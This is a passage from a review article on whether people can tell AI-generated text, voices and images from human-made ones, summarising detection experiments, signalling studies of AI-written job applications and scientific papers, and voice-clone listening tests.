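Readers who can't rely on mistakes to spot a scam usually can't tell that AI wrote it, either. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) investigated why in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. In six experiments, 4,600 people read self-introductions from profiles and judged whether a person or AI had written each one. The human profiles came from real online platforms, and the AI ones came from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two OpenAI models that predate ChatGPT.

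The first three experiments each used a different type of profile, half written by people and half by AI. Participants correctly identified whether a person or AI had written the profile 52.2% of the time for accommodation hosts, about 51.5% for dating profiles and between 50% and 51% for professional profiles. Overall accuracy was 51.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy hardly improved when participants were paid for correct answers on the dating profiles, or when they were told after each professional profile whether they had been right.

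Participants agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would produce, so they were not just guessing. To find out what reasoning they shared, Jakesch and colleagues asked them to explain some of their answers. About 40% of the explanations concerned content, such as stories about family, which people took as a sign of a human author. Another 28% concerned grammar, but participants disagreed about whether mistakes pointed to a poor AI or a fallible person. Tone came up in 24%, and participants associated warmth with a person and monotony with a machine.

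Because people often misreport their own reasoning, Jakesch and colleagues also measured features of the profiles directly. Software counted features such as pronouns and long words, while a separate group of 1,300 people marked profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. The researchers then estimated how each feature related to participants' judgments (cue use, in the lens model's terms) and to the true author (cue validity).

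The table shows some of their results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with AI, below 1 with a human author, and 1 with neither.

| Feature of the profile | What readers thought | Who actually wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
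| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 (no reliable link) |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 (no reliable link) |

Readers correctly treated nonsense and repetition as signs of AI, but gave them too little weight. They also treated grammatical problems as a sign of AI, although the separate group found these in a larger share of human profiles (19.6%) than AI ones (14.8%). A reader who labeled every ungrammatical profile AI-made and every other profile human would be right about 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Readers took talk of family and the use of "I" as signs of a human author, but neither helped distinguish human profiles from AI ones.

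This differs from lie detection, where people mostly rely on the right cues but the cues are weak. Here, some cues were weak and people also misread others. But the mistaken rules explain only part of the failure. All the numbers in the middle column are close to 1, and a statistical model that used the features predicted only 57.6% of participants' answers, so the listed features did not capture much of what influenced individual readers.

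Even these small shared tendencies were enough to exploit. For the last three experiments, Jakesch and colleagues used participants' earlier judgments to train software that predicted which profiles people would take for human, then used it to produce AI profiles that fitted those expectations. New participants judged 65.7% of these profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of profiles by real people and 51.6% of ordinary AI profiles. For professional profiles, the share reached 71%. Mentioning family more often can therefore be enough to make AI text pass as human, without a more intelligent model.

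### Detection since 2025

People seem no better at spotting text from newer models than text from GPT-2 and GPT-3. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. The studies gave 24 estimates of accuracy for text, and only two were clearly above 50%. For example, consumers judging restaurant reviews were right 53% of the time, and trainee teachers judging school essays were right 50%.

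The two estimates that Ramos called clearly above chance were those whose 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, lay entirely above 50%. But he calculated each interval as if every participant had judged one text, however many they had actually judged, which made the intervals for small groups very wide. Two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy program identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet their result didn't count as clearly above chance. So people may well have done better than guessing in some of the other 22 estimates.

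The review has other limits. Ramos searched one database, which returned 22,541 records, and stopped after the 1,200 most relevant because the last 100 had contained nothing suitable. He did not average the results because the studies differed too much. One estimate also seems to mix the ability to tell human and machine translations apart with a tendency to call translations human. In that study, 20 language instructors had a 28% chance of correctly identifying a machine translation, and readers can't tell from that figure alone which of the two explains the result.

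One of the two clear successes came from a study of 576 Hungarian readers, who correctly identified whether a person or an AI wrote a story in 66% of cases. AI models may write less naturally in Hungarian than in English, but a single study can't establish that. The other success came from a conversation experiment with only 21 participants, all women. Those who knew that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who were not warned.

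That contrast may reflect expectations more than ability. People who have no reason to suspect a chatbot will probably assume they are talking to a person. If half of their partners are chatbots, this assumption alone makes them right half of the time. A warning gives them a reason to look for differences. They can also test their partner by asking questions, which readers of a finished text can't do. With 21 people, the confidence interval around 85% would run from about 65% to 95%, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

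Knowing the subject does not reliably help either. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, people with experience of diabetes or back pain were no better than others at telling whether AI had written advice about the condition. Some people detect AI text well, but they seem to be exceptions with particular experience.

### Asking about origin and truth separately

Most of these studies asked only who wrote a text. On the website JudgeGPT, people read short news items and use one slider to rate whether a person or a machine wrote each item, and another to rate whether it is legitimate or fake. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, collected 918 judgments from 154 people. On average, participants gave human-written and AI-written items similar scores on both sliders. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a larger study by the same researchers, reached the same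 conclusion from 2,318 judgments.

The larger study is weaker evidence than its size suggests. AI wrote about 98% of the items, so if participants saw all items equally often, only about 46 judgments concerned human writing. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since 1,054 participants judging at least five items each would have made more than 5,000 judgments. The two studies disagree about which models write most like people. In the first, GPT-4's items seemed far more human than any other model's, while in the second all six models scored close to the middle of the scale.

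Some of the differences between participants looked like response bias. Loth and colleagues divided them into "Skeptics", who scored everything low, and "Believers", who scored everything high, regardless of origin. After about 30 items, participants became less accurate and answered "fake" more often. A tired reader may therefore seem more careful while getting worse at telling items apart.

The larger study's main result is that people found AI-written news about as legitimate as human-written news. If the AI-written items were as accurate as the human-written ones, people didn't misjudge them. The result also doesn't show whether readers would notice a false story. The items included both real and fake news, but the study doesn't report how accurately people told them apart.

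### Can people spot bad text without spotting AI?

Jakesch and colleagues' experiments offer some indirect evidence that flawed writing can still give junk text away. In one task, 1,300 people marked profiles as nonsensical or repetitive without trying to identify the author. A simple rule that called a profile AI-made if at least one of about three raters had marked it for either fault was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people asked directly about the author. Readers could notice faults in the writing but made poor use of them when they tried to work out who wrote it.

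The comparison slightly favors the rule, because the rule combined several people's opinions. It also depended on faults that were common in GPT-2 and GPT-3, and newer models probably produce less nonsense. Still, a reader who finds a text empty or incoherent has a reason to stop reading, whether or not AI wrote it. These faults take longer to notice than a typo, because the reader has to follow what the text says.

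With scams, the request often matters more than the prose. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, classified 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026 and found that 73% asked the reader to follow a link. Better writing doesn't remove that request. But honest emails contain links too, and the study covered only phishing, so the 73% doesn't show how well a link separates phishing from honest email. Scammers also change what they ask for. Among phishing emails about invoices, the share that directed people to offline contact, such as a phone call, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. Someone who had learned to distrust only links would miss these emails.

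Recognizing AI text would not solve the problem either. In Czybik and colleagues' trial, the emails that a researcher wrote by hand drew the most clicks, so a reader who trusted every human-written email would have trusted them.

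## Does polished writing still signal effort and ability?

Reviewers, editors and employers usually read a text to judge something other than the writing, such as whether a study is sound or an applicant can do the job, and they often have little time for each one. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, economist Anaïs Galdin describes employers on a freelancing website who receive about 60 applications within a few minutes. Good writing has been a useful shortcut for such readers, partly because it took effort to produce.

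### Why effort made writing informative

Economists call a cue like this a costly signal. Michael Spence explained in 1973 how such a signal can reveal ability even if it has no value in itself, as long as able people can produce it more easily than others.

Suppose a good programmer needs 10 minutes to tailor an application to a particular job, because she sees at once what the job involves, and a weak programmer needs 40 minutes. If the better chance of being hired is worth 20 minutes of work to each of them, the good programmer will tailor her application and the weak one will send a standard text. An employer can then pick out the good programmer without seeing her code. If AI cuts the time to one minute for both, both will send tailored applications, and the employer can no longer use tailoring to tell them apart.

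### Dense prose in scientific papers

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing style still predicts research quality. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (fields such as physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly the social sciences and law).

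To infer which authors had used AI, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with those of the human authors. They then looked for wording like GPT-3.5's in later abstracts. They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is based on sentence length and syllables per word. They measured quality by whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

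Complex writing in this sense is harder to read, so it is nearly the opposite of fluent writing. It resembles the dense scientific prose that, as Schwarz noted, readers can take as a sign of expertise. Among papers with no detected AI use, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. AI-assisted papers also had more complex writing on average, so AI was producing more of the style that had once accompanied better work.

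Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. For these papers they used reviewers' scores, which were available even for rejected submissions. They also found the reversal when they measured word length or promotional language instead of the Flesch score.

Publication and review scores reflect what reviewers thought of a paper, so the result has at least two possible explanations. Reviewers may have found weak research behind elaborate prose, which is how Kusumegi and colleagues interpret it. Or they may have recognized a chatbot's style and marked the paper down whatever its merits, in which case elaborate prose would predict reviewers' disapproval without being a sign of weak research.

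The method for detecting AI use also relied only on abstracts and probably missed authors who heavily edited the AI's text. Among the papers it did identify, the complexity of the writing may partly reflect how much of the text AI wrote. An author who asked a chatbot to correct a few sentences might keep a plainer style than one who let it draft everything.

Authors also chose whether to use AI. Those with weaker projects or less time may have relied on it more, so the link could change as other researchers adopt it. Another problem is that papers had at most 18 months to reach publication, and many good ones take longer. The ICLR scores avoid this problem but cover only one field. Finally, the data predate AI models that can help substantially with research as well as prose, so AI assistance may now be a weaker sign of poor research.

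Losing polish as a cue may have a benefit, because polished English partly reflects how well authors know the language, which has little to do with the quality of their research. On bioRxiv, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 89% more papers after adopting AI, compared with 40% more for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. These are associations, but they suggest that writing in English had held some researchers back. The increase also means that reviewers face more papers just as polished writing becomes a less reliable shortcut for judging them.

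### Tailored applications on Freelancer.com

Job applications allow a more direct test of costly signalling because researchers can sometimes measure the effort behind them. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a written proposal with each bid for a short project. The data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024.

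The researchers used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18. Most of the score depended on how well the proposal was tailored to the job, including whether the applicant had clearly read the details of the job. The rest depended on general qualities such as clear English and a professional tone. The researchers estimated effort from the time between an applicant opening the job post and applying.

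Before ChatGPT, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved the applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26. This advantage came from tailoring. Employers showed no reliable willingness to pay for the general qualities, so polish alone did little for applicants on this website even before AI.

Proposals that took longer to write were more tailored, and hired workers who had spent longer on their proposals were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Tailoring therefore gave employers some information about how well a person would work, even though the average proposal took only about a minute and a half to write.

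In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that wrote a tailored proposal with one click. Proposals written with it later averaged 11.9 points for tailoring, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. By spring 2024, the advantage of a one-standard-deviation higher score had fallen from about $26 to $15. According to the paper's abstract, employers valued tailoring before language models "but not after". These estimates show that employers still valued it, though much less.

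The score also stopped predicting five-star ratings, but the time a worker had spent on the proposal predicted them almost as strongly as before. Effort was still a sign of good work, but employers could no longer infer it from the text. Among proposals written with the website's tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated how losing this signal would affect hiring. They used data from before ChatGPT and made written proposals completely uninformative while holding other effects of AI constant. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Real employers still gave tailoring some weight in 2024, so the actual changes may have been smaller.

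The able workers lost out in the simulation partly because they tended to have higher costs and could not compete as well on price. Employers hardly suffered, because average wages fell by 5%, which roughly made up for hiring less able people. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%. Losing a signal can therefore hurt the people who relied on sending it much more than it hurts the market as a whole.

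### How a few AI letters can weaken the cue

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same tool using about 5.5 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by the word overlap between the application and the job post. After the tool's launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) weakened by 51%, and the link between tailoring and job offers weakened by 79%. Employers relied slightly more on workers' review scores when choosing whom to contact.

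Workers had written only 17% of the applications with the tool. But employers couldn't see which ones, so they had reason to discount every well-tailored application. A simple model in the paper assumes that the tool adds the same amount of tailoring to any application that uses it, and that able and weak workers are equally likely to have it. Under these assumptions, the link between tailoring and ability keeps this share of its original strength:

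1 / (1 + A² × p × (1 − p))

Here A is how much the tool raises tailoring, in standard deviations of tailoring before its launch, and p is the share of applications that use the tool. Cui and colleagues estimated A at about 1.36. If p is 0.17, the link would keep 79% of its strength.

The observed fall was much larger. Some applicants probably used other chatbots, but in this model that alone would not explain a fall that large, because the link would keep 68% of its strength even if half of the applications had the boost. Employers may have discounted tailored applications more than they needed to. The tool also helped weak writers more than it does in the model, with the best writers gaining about 27% less tailoring than the worst.

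Unequal help from AI matters more as its use spreads. If everyone used the tool and gained equally, p would be 1 and the formula would give 1. Every application would improve, but the differences between applicants would remain, so employers could adjust by raising their standards. A lasting loss of information therefore depends largely on whether AI helps some applicants more than others.

### Better letters without more interviews

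In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 job-seeking students in the Netherlands to write cover letters in spring 2024 for entry-level jobs at one of four large companies. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT, after a short lesson on how to prompt it, and the rest could not. Two recruiters from the relevant company graded each letter without knowing about the two groups.

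ChatGPT raised the average grade of students' application letters by 0.22 standard deviations, although the evidence was fairly weak. Weaker letters improved most. The gains came mainly in the introduction and closing, while the section on the applicant's motivation did not reliably improve. ChatGPT also did not reliably make recruiters more willing to invite an applicant. Their willingness depended most on motivation and on the letter's clarity and layout. With only 137 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

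The letters also show why correct writing should be distinguished from clear writing. Access to ChatGPT reduced language errors by 37%, but it also made the letters harder to read. Their Flesch Reading Ease score fell by 12%, mainly because the words were longer. Recruiters rated the clarity and layout of letters written with and without access about the same.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters working online each graded five letters from a set of 12. Abbas Nejad and colleagues told one group nothing about AI, told another that some letters were written with help from ChatGPT, and told a third which ones. The second group identified the AI-assisted letters correctly only 49% of the time.

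Knowing a letter's origin mattered most for strong letters. Recruiters who knew that a strong letter had been written without ChatGPT graded it about 0.25 standard deviations higher than recruiters who knew only that some letters were AI-assisted. This fits costly signalling, because a strong letter is better evidence of ability if the applicant had no help. But the informed recruiters' grades were only 0.09 standard deviations higher than those of recruiters told nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing only that some letters were AI-assisted may have made recruiters suspicious and lowered their grades for strong human-written letters, and disclosing each letter's origin may only have undone that. The set contained just two strong letters written without ChatGPT, so the result may not apply to others.

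### When AI makes a signal more informative

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright argue in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI could also help readers recognize ability. They model how expertise and AI together affect the quality of a pitch, and the result depends on whether experts gain more from AI than other people do. The table illustrates this with invented scores for two applicants.

| Effect of AI | Able applicant | Weak applicant | What happens to the cue |
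|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7 | 4 | The better text comes from the able applicant |
| Both gain 2 | 9 | 6 | The gap stays the same |
| Able gains 1, weak gains 3 | 8 | 7 | The cue fades |
| Able gains 1, weak gains 5 | 8 | 9 | The cue reverses |
| Able gains 3, weak gains 1 | 10 | 5 | The cue becomes clearer |

When there are many applicants, AI does not make readers more accurate if it helps experts only slightly more than other people. Some people get more from AI for reasons unrelated to expertise, which adds noise to the comparison. Readers become more accurate only if experts gain much more or much less than others, by enough to outweigh that noise. If experts gained far less, readers who knew this could take a weaker pitch as a sign of expertise, but the paper considers this case less likely in practice.

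Cowgill and colleagues tested the model in 2023 with 343 people who wrote job applications or business pitches. Each wrote about a field they had worked in and one they had not, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with relevant experience judged how likely each writer was to be an expert. Unlike employers on Freelancer.com, these judges knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT.

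Overall, ChatGPT raised the ratings of the pitches but made the evaluators 4% to 9% less accurate. The average squared difference between their estimates and the truth barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.31, while the logarithm of that difference increased more clearly. Evaluators mainly became less certain about who the experts were, not more likely to think that a writer was an expert.

The pattern differed for writers from countries where English is not the main language, such as France, Mexico and South Korea. Experts in this group gained more from ChatGPT than non-experts did, and the estimates imply that evaluators' errors fell by about 16%. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts knew enough English terms from their field to guide the chatbot well. This supports the idea that AI can make ability easier to see, but only for one group and one type of error. A second measure, based on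 evaluators' uncertainty, showed no reliable difference between the groups.

Cui and colleagues' data contain a similar hint. Workers who wrote better applications before the tool arrived tended to spend longer editing its drafts, and longer editing went with more job offers. This seems to conflict with Galdin and Silbert's finding that AI-written proposals became less tailored when workers spent longer on them. Workers may have replaced phrases that echoed the job post with something more useful, which a measure of tailoring could miss, but neither study tested this explanation.

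### Fading and reversal

Employers on Freelancer.com still preferred tailored proposals in 2024, but less than before. Among AI-assisted scientific papers only, the usual cue reversed, and complex writing became a sign of lower quality. Readers can ignore a cue that has faded completely, but they can still use a reversed one by interpreting it the opposite way.

Reviewers can use that reversed cue only if they know which papers are AI-assisted. Suppose half the papers in a pile are AI-assisted, the two halves are equally good on average, and dense prose is as bad a sign in the AI-assisted papers as it is a good sign in the others. Dense prose then predicts nothing about quality across the whole pile, so the cue no longer helps a reviewer who can't tell the halves apart.

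In the laboratory, people learned to treat clear print as a sign of falsehood because that rule held for every statement they saw. But a reviewer who learned from AI-assisted papers to distrust dense prose would also distrust it in human-written papers, where Kusumegi and colleagues found that it still accompanied better results.

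## Can listeners still hear that a voice is synthetic?

A robotic voice is a production flaw, like a typo, that viewers can notice within seconds. It helps them avoid low-quality content only if synthetic voices still sound different from human ones and producers who use them tend to be less careful than those who don't. Researchers have tested the first condition far more than the second.

### Why synthetic voices sounded robotic

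Text-to-speech software has to supply details that a text leaves out, such as which word to stress. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) gives the example "I like apples", in which a speaker might stress any one of the three words. Many older systems learned an average of the possible readings, which no person would say. Averaging the pitch made the intonation flat, and averaging other features of the sound made the voice muffled or buzzy.

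Other systems, including those behind early versions of Siri and Alexa, joined short pieces of recorded speech. Each piece sounded human, but neighboring pieces did not always match, so listeners could sometimes hear the joins.

Neural networks later learned to generate the sound wave directly, which made joining recordings unnecessary. Newer models also choose one plausible way of saying a sentence instead of averaging several, so their pitch and timing vary more like a person's. Many can also imitate a particular speaker from a short recording, which is called voice cloning.

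Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) note in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* that people still listen for robotic intonation and odd pauses or breathing, although modern systems no longer reliably produce them.

### Cloned voices and generic voices

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 Americans with software from ElevenLabs. They played single clips, half of them real, to 300 people and asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated. Listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. These averages give a d' of about 0.7, so people could tell the voices apart, but not well.

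Besides voice clones, ElevenLabs generates generic voices that imitate nobody in particular. Producers use such voices for advertisements, audiobooks and online videos. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared both types with human voices in three experiments, each with 50 British listeners. The table shows how often listeners judged each type of voice to be human.

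| Voices in the experiment | Human voices | Generic voices | Clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and generic | 81% | 41% | – |
| Human and cloned | 62% | – | 58% |
| All three | 72% | 39% | 70% |

Listeners could barely tell cloned voices from human ones, but they often recognized generic AI voices as synthetic. A viewer is therefore more likely to notice that a narrator is synthetic when the voice is generic than when it is cloned.

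All three experiments used the same human recordings, yet listeners trusted them less when the only other voices were convincing clones. How human a voice sounds therefore depends partly on the other voices people have been hearing. Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths and other noises from every clip, which may have made the real voices harder to recognize as human.

### Recognizing a person is a different task

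Scammers often need a voice to sound like a particular person, such as a victim's daughter. Barrington and colleagues tested this with another 304 people, who heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. They did not know that some of the voices were synthetic.

When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices. Listeners weren't just calling every pair the same, so the clones captured much of what makes a voice recognizable.

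These results don't show whether listeners noticed that the clones were synthetic, because nobody asked them. People can hear that a voice is artificial and still recognize whom it imitates, as they do with a parody of a politician. Detecting a synthetic voice and recognizing whose voice it is also matter in different situations. Someone who gets a call from a relative asking for money needs to know whose voice it is, but a viewer deciding whether to watch a history video usually doesn't.

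The listeners in this experiment were judging strangers' voices, and knowing a voice well might help. *Human perception of audio deepfakes* (San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which people detected about 80% of synthetic voices when the speakers were famous. But in the 2025 paper's own experiment, Japanese listeners did not reliably benefit from knowing a celebrity's voice.

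### Are people better at detecting voices than text or images?

People seem to detect synthetic voices better than synthetic text or images, but the evidence is limited. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, found that average accuracy was highest for audio, at 62%, though the plausible range was 38% to 83%. Ramos also found that voice was the only format in which every estimate was clearly above chance, but he had only three voice studies, compared with 24 estimates for text.

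Two of the three were by Barrington and colleagues and by Lavan and colleagues. The estimate from Lavan and colleagues must come mainly from the generic voices, because listeners were right only about 52% of the time when they compared human voices with clones. With 50 listeners, that result would not have been clearly above chance under Ramos's method.

Accuracy was highest in the third study, by Yoon, Oh and Kent (2026), in which 36 native Korean listeners correctly identified the type of voice in 75.4% of trials. Synthetic Korean might be easier to recognize than synthetic English, or the study might have used a weaker generator. Ramos's summary doesn't name the generator, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

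In a much larger test, listeners' accuracy depended on which system generated the voice. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game in English with voices from 138 systems. Players correctly identified 75.4% of the fakes from an older type of neural system, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. The second figure is almost the same as Barrington and colleagues' result for ElevenLabs clones.

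The game repeated a study from 2021, which allows a comparison over time:

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake voices judged correctly | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real voices judged correctly | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| d' (calculated from these rates) | 1.21 | 0.92 |

Müller and Choong conclude that people have come to distrust real voices, not that they have become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. But the d' values suggest that players also got worse at telling real voices from fake ones, since suspicion alone would have led them to catch more fakes, and they caught slightly fewer.

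Some of the change may come from the recordings, since the 2026 game took some of its real voices from collections that did not exist in 2021. The players also chose to take part and learned the right answer after each clip, so they probably did better than an ordinary audience would.

Even these results may be out of date for the best current voices. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a comparison of speech systems, includes Eleven v3, a newer ElevenLabs model than the one Lavan and colleagues used for their clones. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) had only three listeners try to pick the real recording from pairs that included speech from Qwen3-TTS, a recent open model.

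### Scripts, conversations and other languages

People also seem to detect synthetic voices more easily when the speech is unscripted. In a follow-up by Barrington and colleagues with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips and 76.7% for unscripted ones. San Segundo and colleagues found a similar difference when Spanish listeners judged real and cloned Spanish voices. The listeners correctly judged 74% of interview clips but only 57% of audiobook clips.

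This makes synthetic narrators harder for viewers to avoid, because narrators usually read from a script. But narration lasts much longer than the clips in these experiments, which should make a synthetic voice easier to detect. Barrington and colleagues' clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners were more accurate with longer ones.

The Spanish pattern did not hold for the 26 Japanese listeners in San Segundo and colleagues' experiment, who correctly judged about 65% of both real and cloned Japanese clips. They did much worse with cloned Spanish voices, identifying fewer than 40% as artificial. People may find it harder to notice a synthetic narrator in a language they don't speak. Native listeners can struggle too. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), 30 Mandarin speakers were poor at telling cloned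 voices from real ones, both before and after 12 minutes of training.

Listeners can still usually tell that a voice is synthetic in conversation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine AI systems from 2025, then asked 397 others whether the second speaker in each dialogue was human. Listeners judged the AI systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. They judged real people to be human in 87% of English dialogues and 70% of Chinese ones.

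The AI systems had many of the old robotic features, including regular rhythm, misplaced stress and few breaths or filler words. But listeners could also judge the systems by how they behaved in conversation, so these results provide little evidence about a narrator who reads from a script and never has to respond.

A producer can write some of the missing features into a script, which makes them poor evidence that a person is speaking. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote short scam calls containing "uh", "um" and brief pauses, then had both people and AI voices read them. The 22 listeners often took such features as signs of a person, and they identified only 37.5% of the clips correctly. The experiment used only two human speakers and two AI voices, so the low score may reflect something unusual about those four.

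None of these experiments tested voices over a phone line. Phone audio usually loses some detail, which might hide the flaws in a synthetic voice and make real voices sound less natural. Background noise is unlikely to help listeners tell the two apart. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiments often mentioned it as a clue, but it had no significant effect on their performance.

### Do listeners trust a synthetic narrator less?

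Few studies have directly tested how synthetic narration affects belief in news or online videos. Most of the relevant studies measure impressions of the speaker instead, and their results conflict.

In Lavan and colleagues' first experiment, listeners who didn't yet know that some voices were synthetic rated generic AI voices as slightly more trustworthy than human ones (58 against 54 on a 0–100 scale). When they later had to decide which voices were human, they identified most of the generic ones as AI, so sounding artificial hadn't kept those voices from seeming trustworthy.

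Listeners in the second experiment rated cloned voices about as trustworthy as human ones. But in *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025), 40 Chinese listeners formed better social impressions of human voices than of cloned ones. Lavan and colleagues also cite several older studies in which people preferred human voices, perhaps because synthetic voices sounded less natural then.

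A synthetic voice may also affect listeners who don't identify it. Erscoi and Kinnunen asked 47 people to mark any parts of a recording that sounded artificial. The listeners missed more than half of the speech in fully synthetic recordings, but they still rated the voice's qualities differently in synthetic and real recordings. Because marking nothing meant accepting the whole recording as real, this test probably makes detection look worse than a simple choice between "real" and "AI" would.

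Lavan and colleagues used sentences about rainbows, which gave listeners little reason to doubt the content. In *The label effect in speech perception*, Kipp, Hanenberg and colleagues came closer to real narration by having 200 people rate novel excerpts read by human or AI voices. They also mislabeled some voices, which can separate the effect of the sound from the effect of the label. But a novel has no factual claims for listeners to accept or reject.

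A better test would use the same factual video with a human narrator, a convincing synthetic one and an obviously robotic one. Researchers could measure separately whether viewers believed the claims and whether they kept watching, because some viewers might stop if the voice is unpleasant, even if they believe the claims.

### Is a synthetic narrator still a sign of junk?

Even if listeners do trust synthetic narrators less, they may be wrong to, because careful producers can also use synthetic voices to save money, translate their work or narrate it when they can't speak. Viewers also misjudge which voices are synthetic, which makes a synthetic voice an even weaker cue to quality.

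To see how these problems combine, suppose half the videos in a feed are junk and 60% of the junk has a synthetic narrator. Both figures are invented. Suppose also that viewers do as well as Müller and Choong's players did with commercial voices, noticing 61% of synthetic narrators and wrongly suspecting 36% of human ones.

| Share of good videos with a synthetic narrator | Chance of junk if the narrator is synthetic | Chance of junk if the narrator sounds synthetic |
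|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 57% |
| 40% | 60% | 53% |

In the first row, synthetic narration is a strong sign of junk, but a viewer judging by ear gets only a weak clue. In the second row, a viewer who suspects that a voice is synthetic learns almost nothing about the video from that.

An unmistakably robotic voice could be more informative, because viewers would rarely misidentify it. According to Barrington and colleagues, ElevenLabs offered voice cloning for as little as $5 a month, so a producer who still uses a robotic voice may not care how the video sounds. But King notes that some older systems remain in use because they need little computing power, and a careful person might use one for that reason. It is still an open question how often robotic voices accompany careless content.

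Mistakes in reading the script may be a better sign of carelessness. King explains that some recent systems interpret text worse than older ones, even though their voices sound more natural. A system might read "Wed 1st" as "wed first" or mispronounce an unusual name. Anyone who listened to the narration could catch such errors, so a video full of them probably wasn't checked carefully. A viewer can draw that conclusion without deciding whether the narrator is human.

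## Can viewers still see that an image or video is synthetic?

Guides to spotting AI images have taught people to look for flaws such as distorted hands. These are production flaws, like typos and robotic voices, so they should become rarer as generators improve. Most of the evidence comes from quizzes in which people sort real pictures from synthetic ones. These quizzes test whether people can tell that AI made a picture, but not whether they can tell that it is misleading or careless.

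### The flaws people learned to look for

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, collected advice from guides, research and online forums on how to spot AI-generated images. The signs included misaligned eyes, odd teeth, hair and fingers, shadows and reflections that don't fit the scene, garbled text, and pictures as perfect as a photo shoot. The researchers expanded the list to include objects that could not work as built and people shown in ways that don't fit their culture.

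Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. They learn from existing pictures what usually appears next to what, but no step counts fingers or works out what a mirror should reflect. Some mistakes are easier to see than others. A sixth finger looks wrong at once, and a few wrong letters can make a sign unreadable, but a slightly wrong leaf still looks like a leaf. In video, objects also have to stay the same from one frame to the next, and lips have to match the sound. Older tools often altered a face in existing footage, so the mouth could easily fall out of sync with the voice.

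Developers have since reduced many of these flaws. Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, note that OpenAI's 4o image model can write coherent text and draw correct shadows and reflections. Google's Veo 3 generates video with sound, including speech that matches the lips. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026) said that distorted fingers and unnatural eyes have largely disappeared, although the article features a quiz from Veriff, which sells identity checks.

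Australian researchers warn that many people still rely on outdated visual cues (Gilbert, 2026, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*). Someone who checks the hands in a picture and finds nothing wrong may be too confident that it is real.

### How often people are right

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* by Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) is the published version of the meta-analysis that found the highest accuracy for voices. It pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants:

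| Type of content | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
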